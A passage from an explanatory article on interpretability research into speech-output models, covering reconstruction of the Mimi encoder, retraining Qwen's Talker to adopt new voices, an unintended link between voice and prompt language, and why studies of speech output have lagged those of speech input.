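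Calibration also showed that one test was misleading. Chen had changed single tokens and checked which changes moved the acoustic decoder's output away from the original recording. The results pointed to the standard version of Mimi, but a decoder that had never been trained on that version's tokens gave results that pointed to it too. A convincing pattern in the sound can therefore be weak evidence of how a model was trained, unless researchers check it against models whose training they know.

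The reconstruction identifies how the encoder behaves, but not its exact weights. The test couldn't detect random changes to the weights that altered 2 to 10 per cent of the tokens at levels 1 to 4. The exact version of the encoder hardly mattered for adapting the Talker to a new voice. The handling of the last, incomplete frame of a recording mattered more, because a widely used software library encodes it differently from Kyutai's software. When the Talker was trained on the library's tokens, 44 to 55 per cent of its sentences ended in a burst of noise. Adding silence to the end of each recording before encoding fixed this.

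Researchers can now retrain the Talker under controlled conditions. In an early experiment, Chen trained small sets of extra weights for the Talker and for the module that predicts the finer levels, and found that the extra weights for the Talker carried the new voice. This is consistent with Vigneaux and Cole's finding that the backbone determines the melody.

Chen also trained the model on one Chinese and one English speaker. When users asked questions in spoken English, the English voice drifted towards the Chinese speaker's. Its similarity to the English voice in answers to written questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81. The model seems to have tied each voice partly to the language of the prompt, which nobody had intended. Patching could show where in the model the spoken question changes the voice.

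This work also makes impersonation easier. Chen found that 2.5 minutes of speech was enough to give the Talker a new voice, and released the software, asking people to use it only with the speaker's consent. The method can't be repeated on Qwen3.5-Omni, whose weights Alibaba had not released by November 2026.

### Difficulty or priorities

Research on speech output may have started later mainly because fewer people had tried it. Some evidence supports this. In February 2026, AudioSAE left audio generation to future work. By June, one of its researchers, Georgii Aparin, had helped apply the same type of autoencoder to CosyVoice 3, using the same basic steering formula as the Whisper hallucination study. Kuli, an independent researcher, steered Moshi's emotions on a laptop graphics card two years after Kyutai described the model.

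Many voice models are also newer than Whisper, which dates from 2022. AudioSAE appeared more than three years after Whisper, while Verdini and colleagues published their steering experiments on Qwen3-TTS about eight months after its technical report. Research on speech output has therefore sometimes followed a model's release more quickly than research on speech input.

When researchers do study speech output, their results are less precise, and priorities don't explain this. Koriagin and colleagues had more trouble confirming labels for audio features than for text features in the same model, and Kuli could read anger in Moshi's activations more easily than produce it. Most likely, priorities account for much of the delay, and the difficulty of measuring tone accounts for the weaker results.

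One experiment could help separate the two explanations. Text-to-speech models sometimes repeat or skip words, and researchers can count these errors with a speech recogniser, without judging style. They could patch the attention heads that link speech tokens to the text while a model is repeating itself, as Glazer and colleagues did with Whisper. If one or two heads controlled the repetition, this would suggest that output research can be as precise as input research when the outcome is easy to score.
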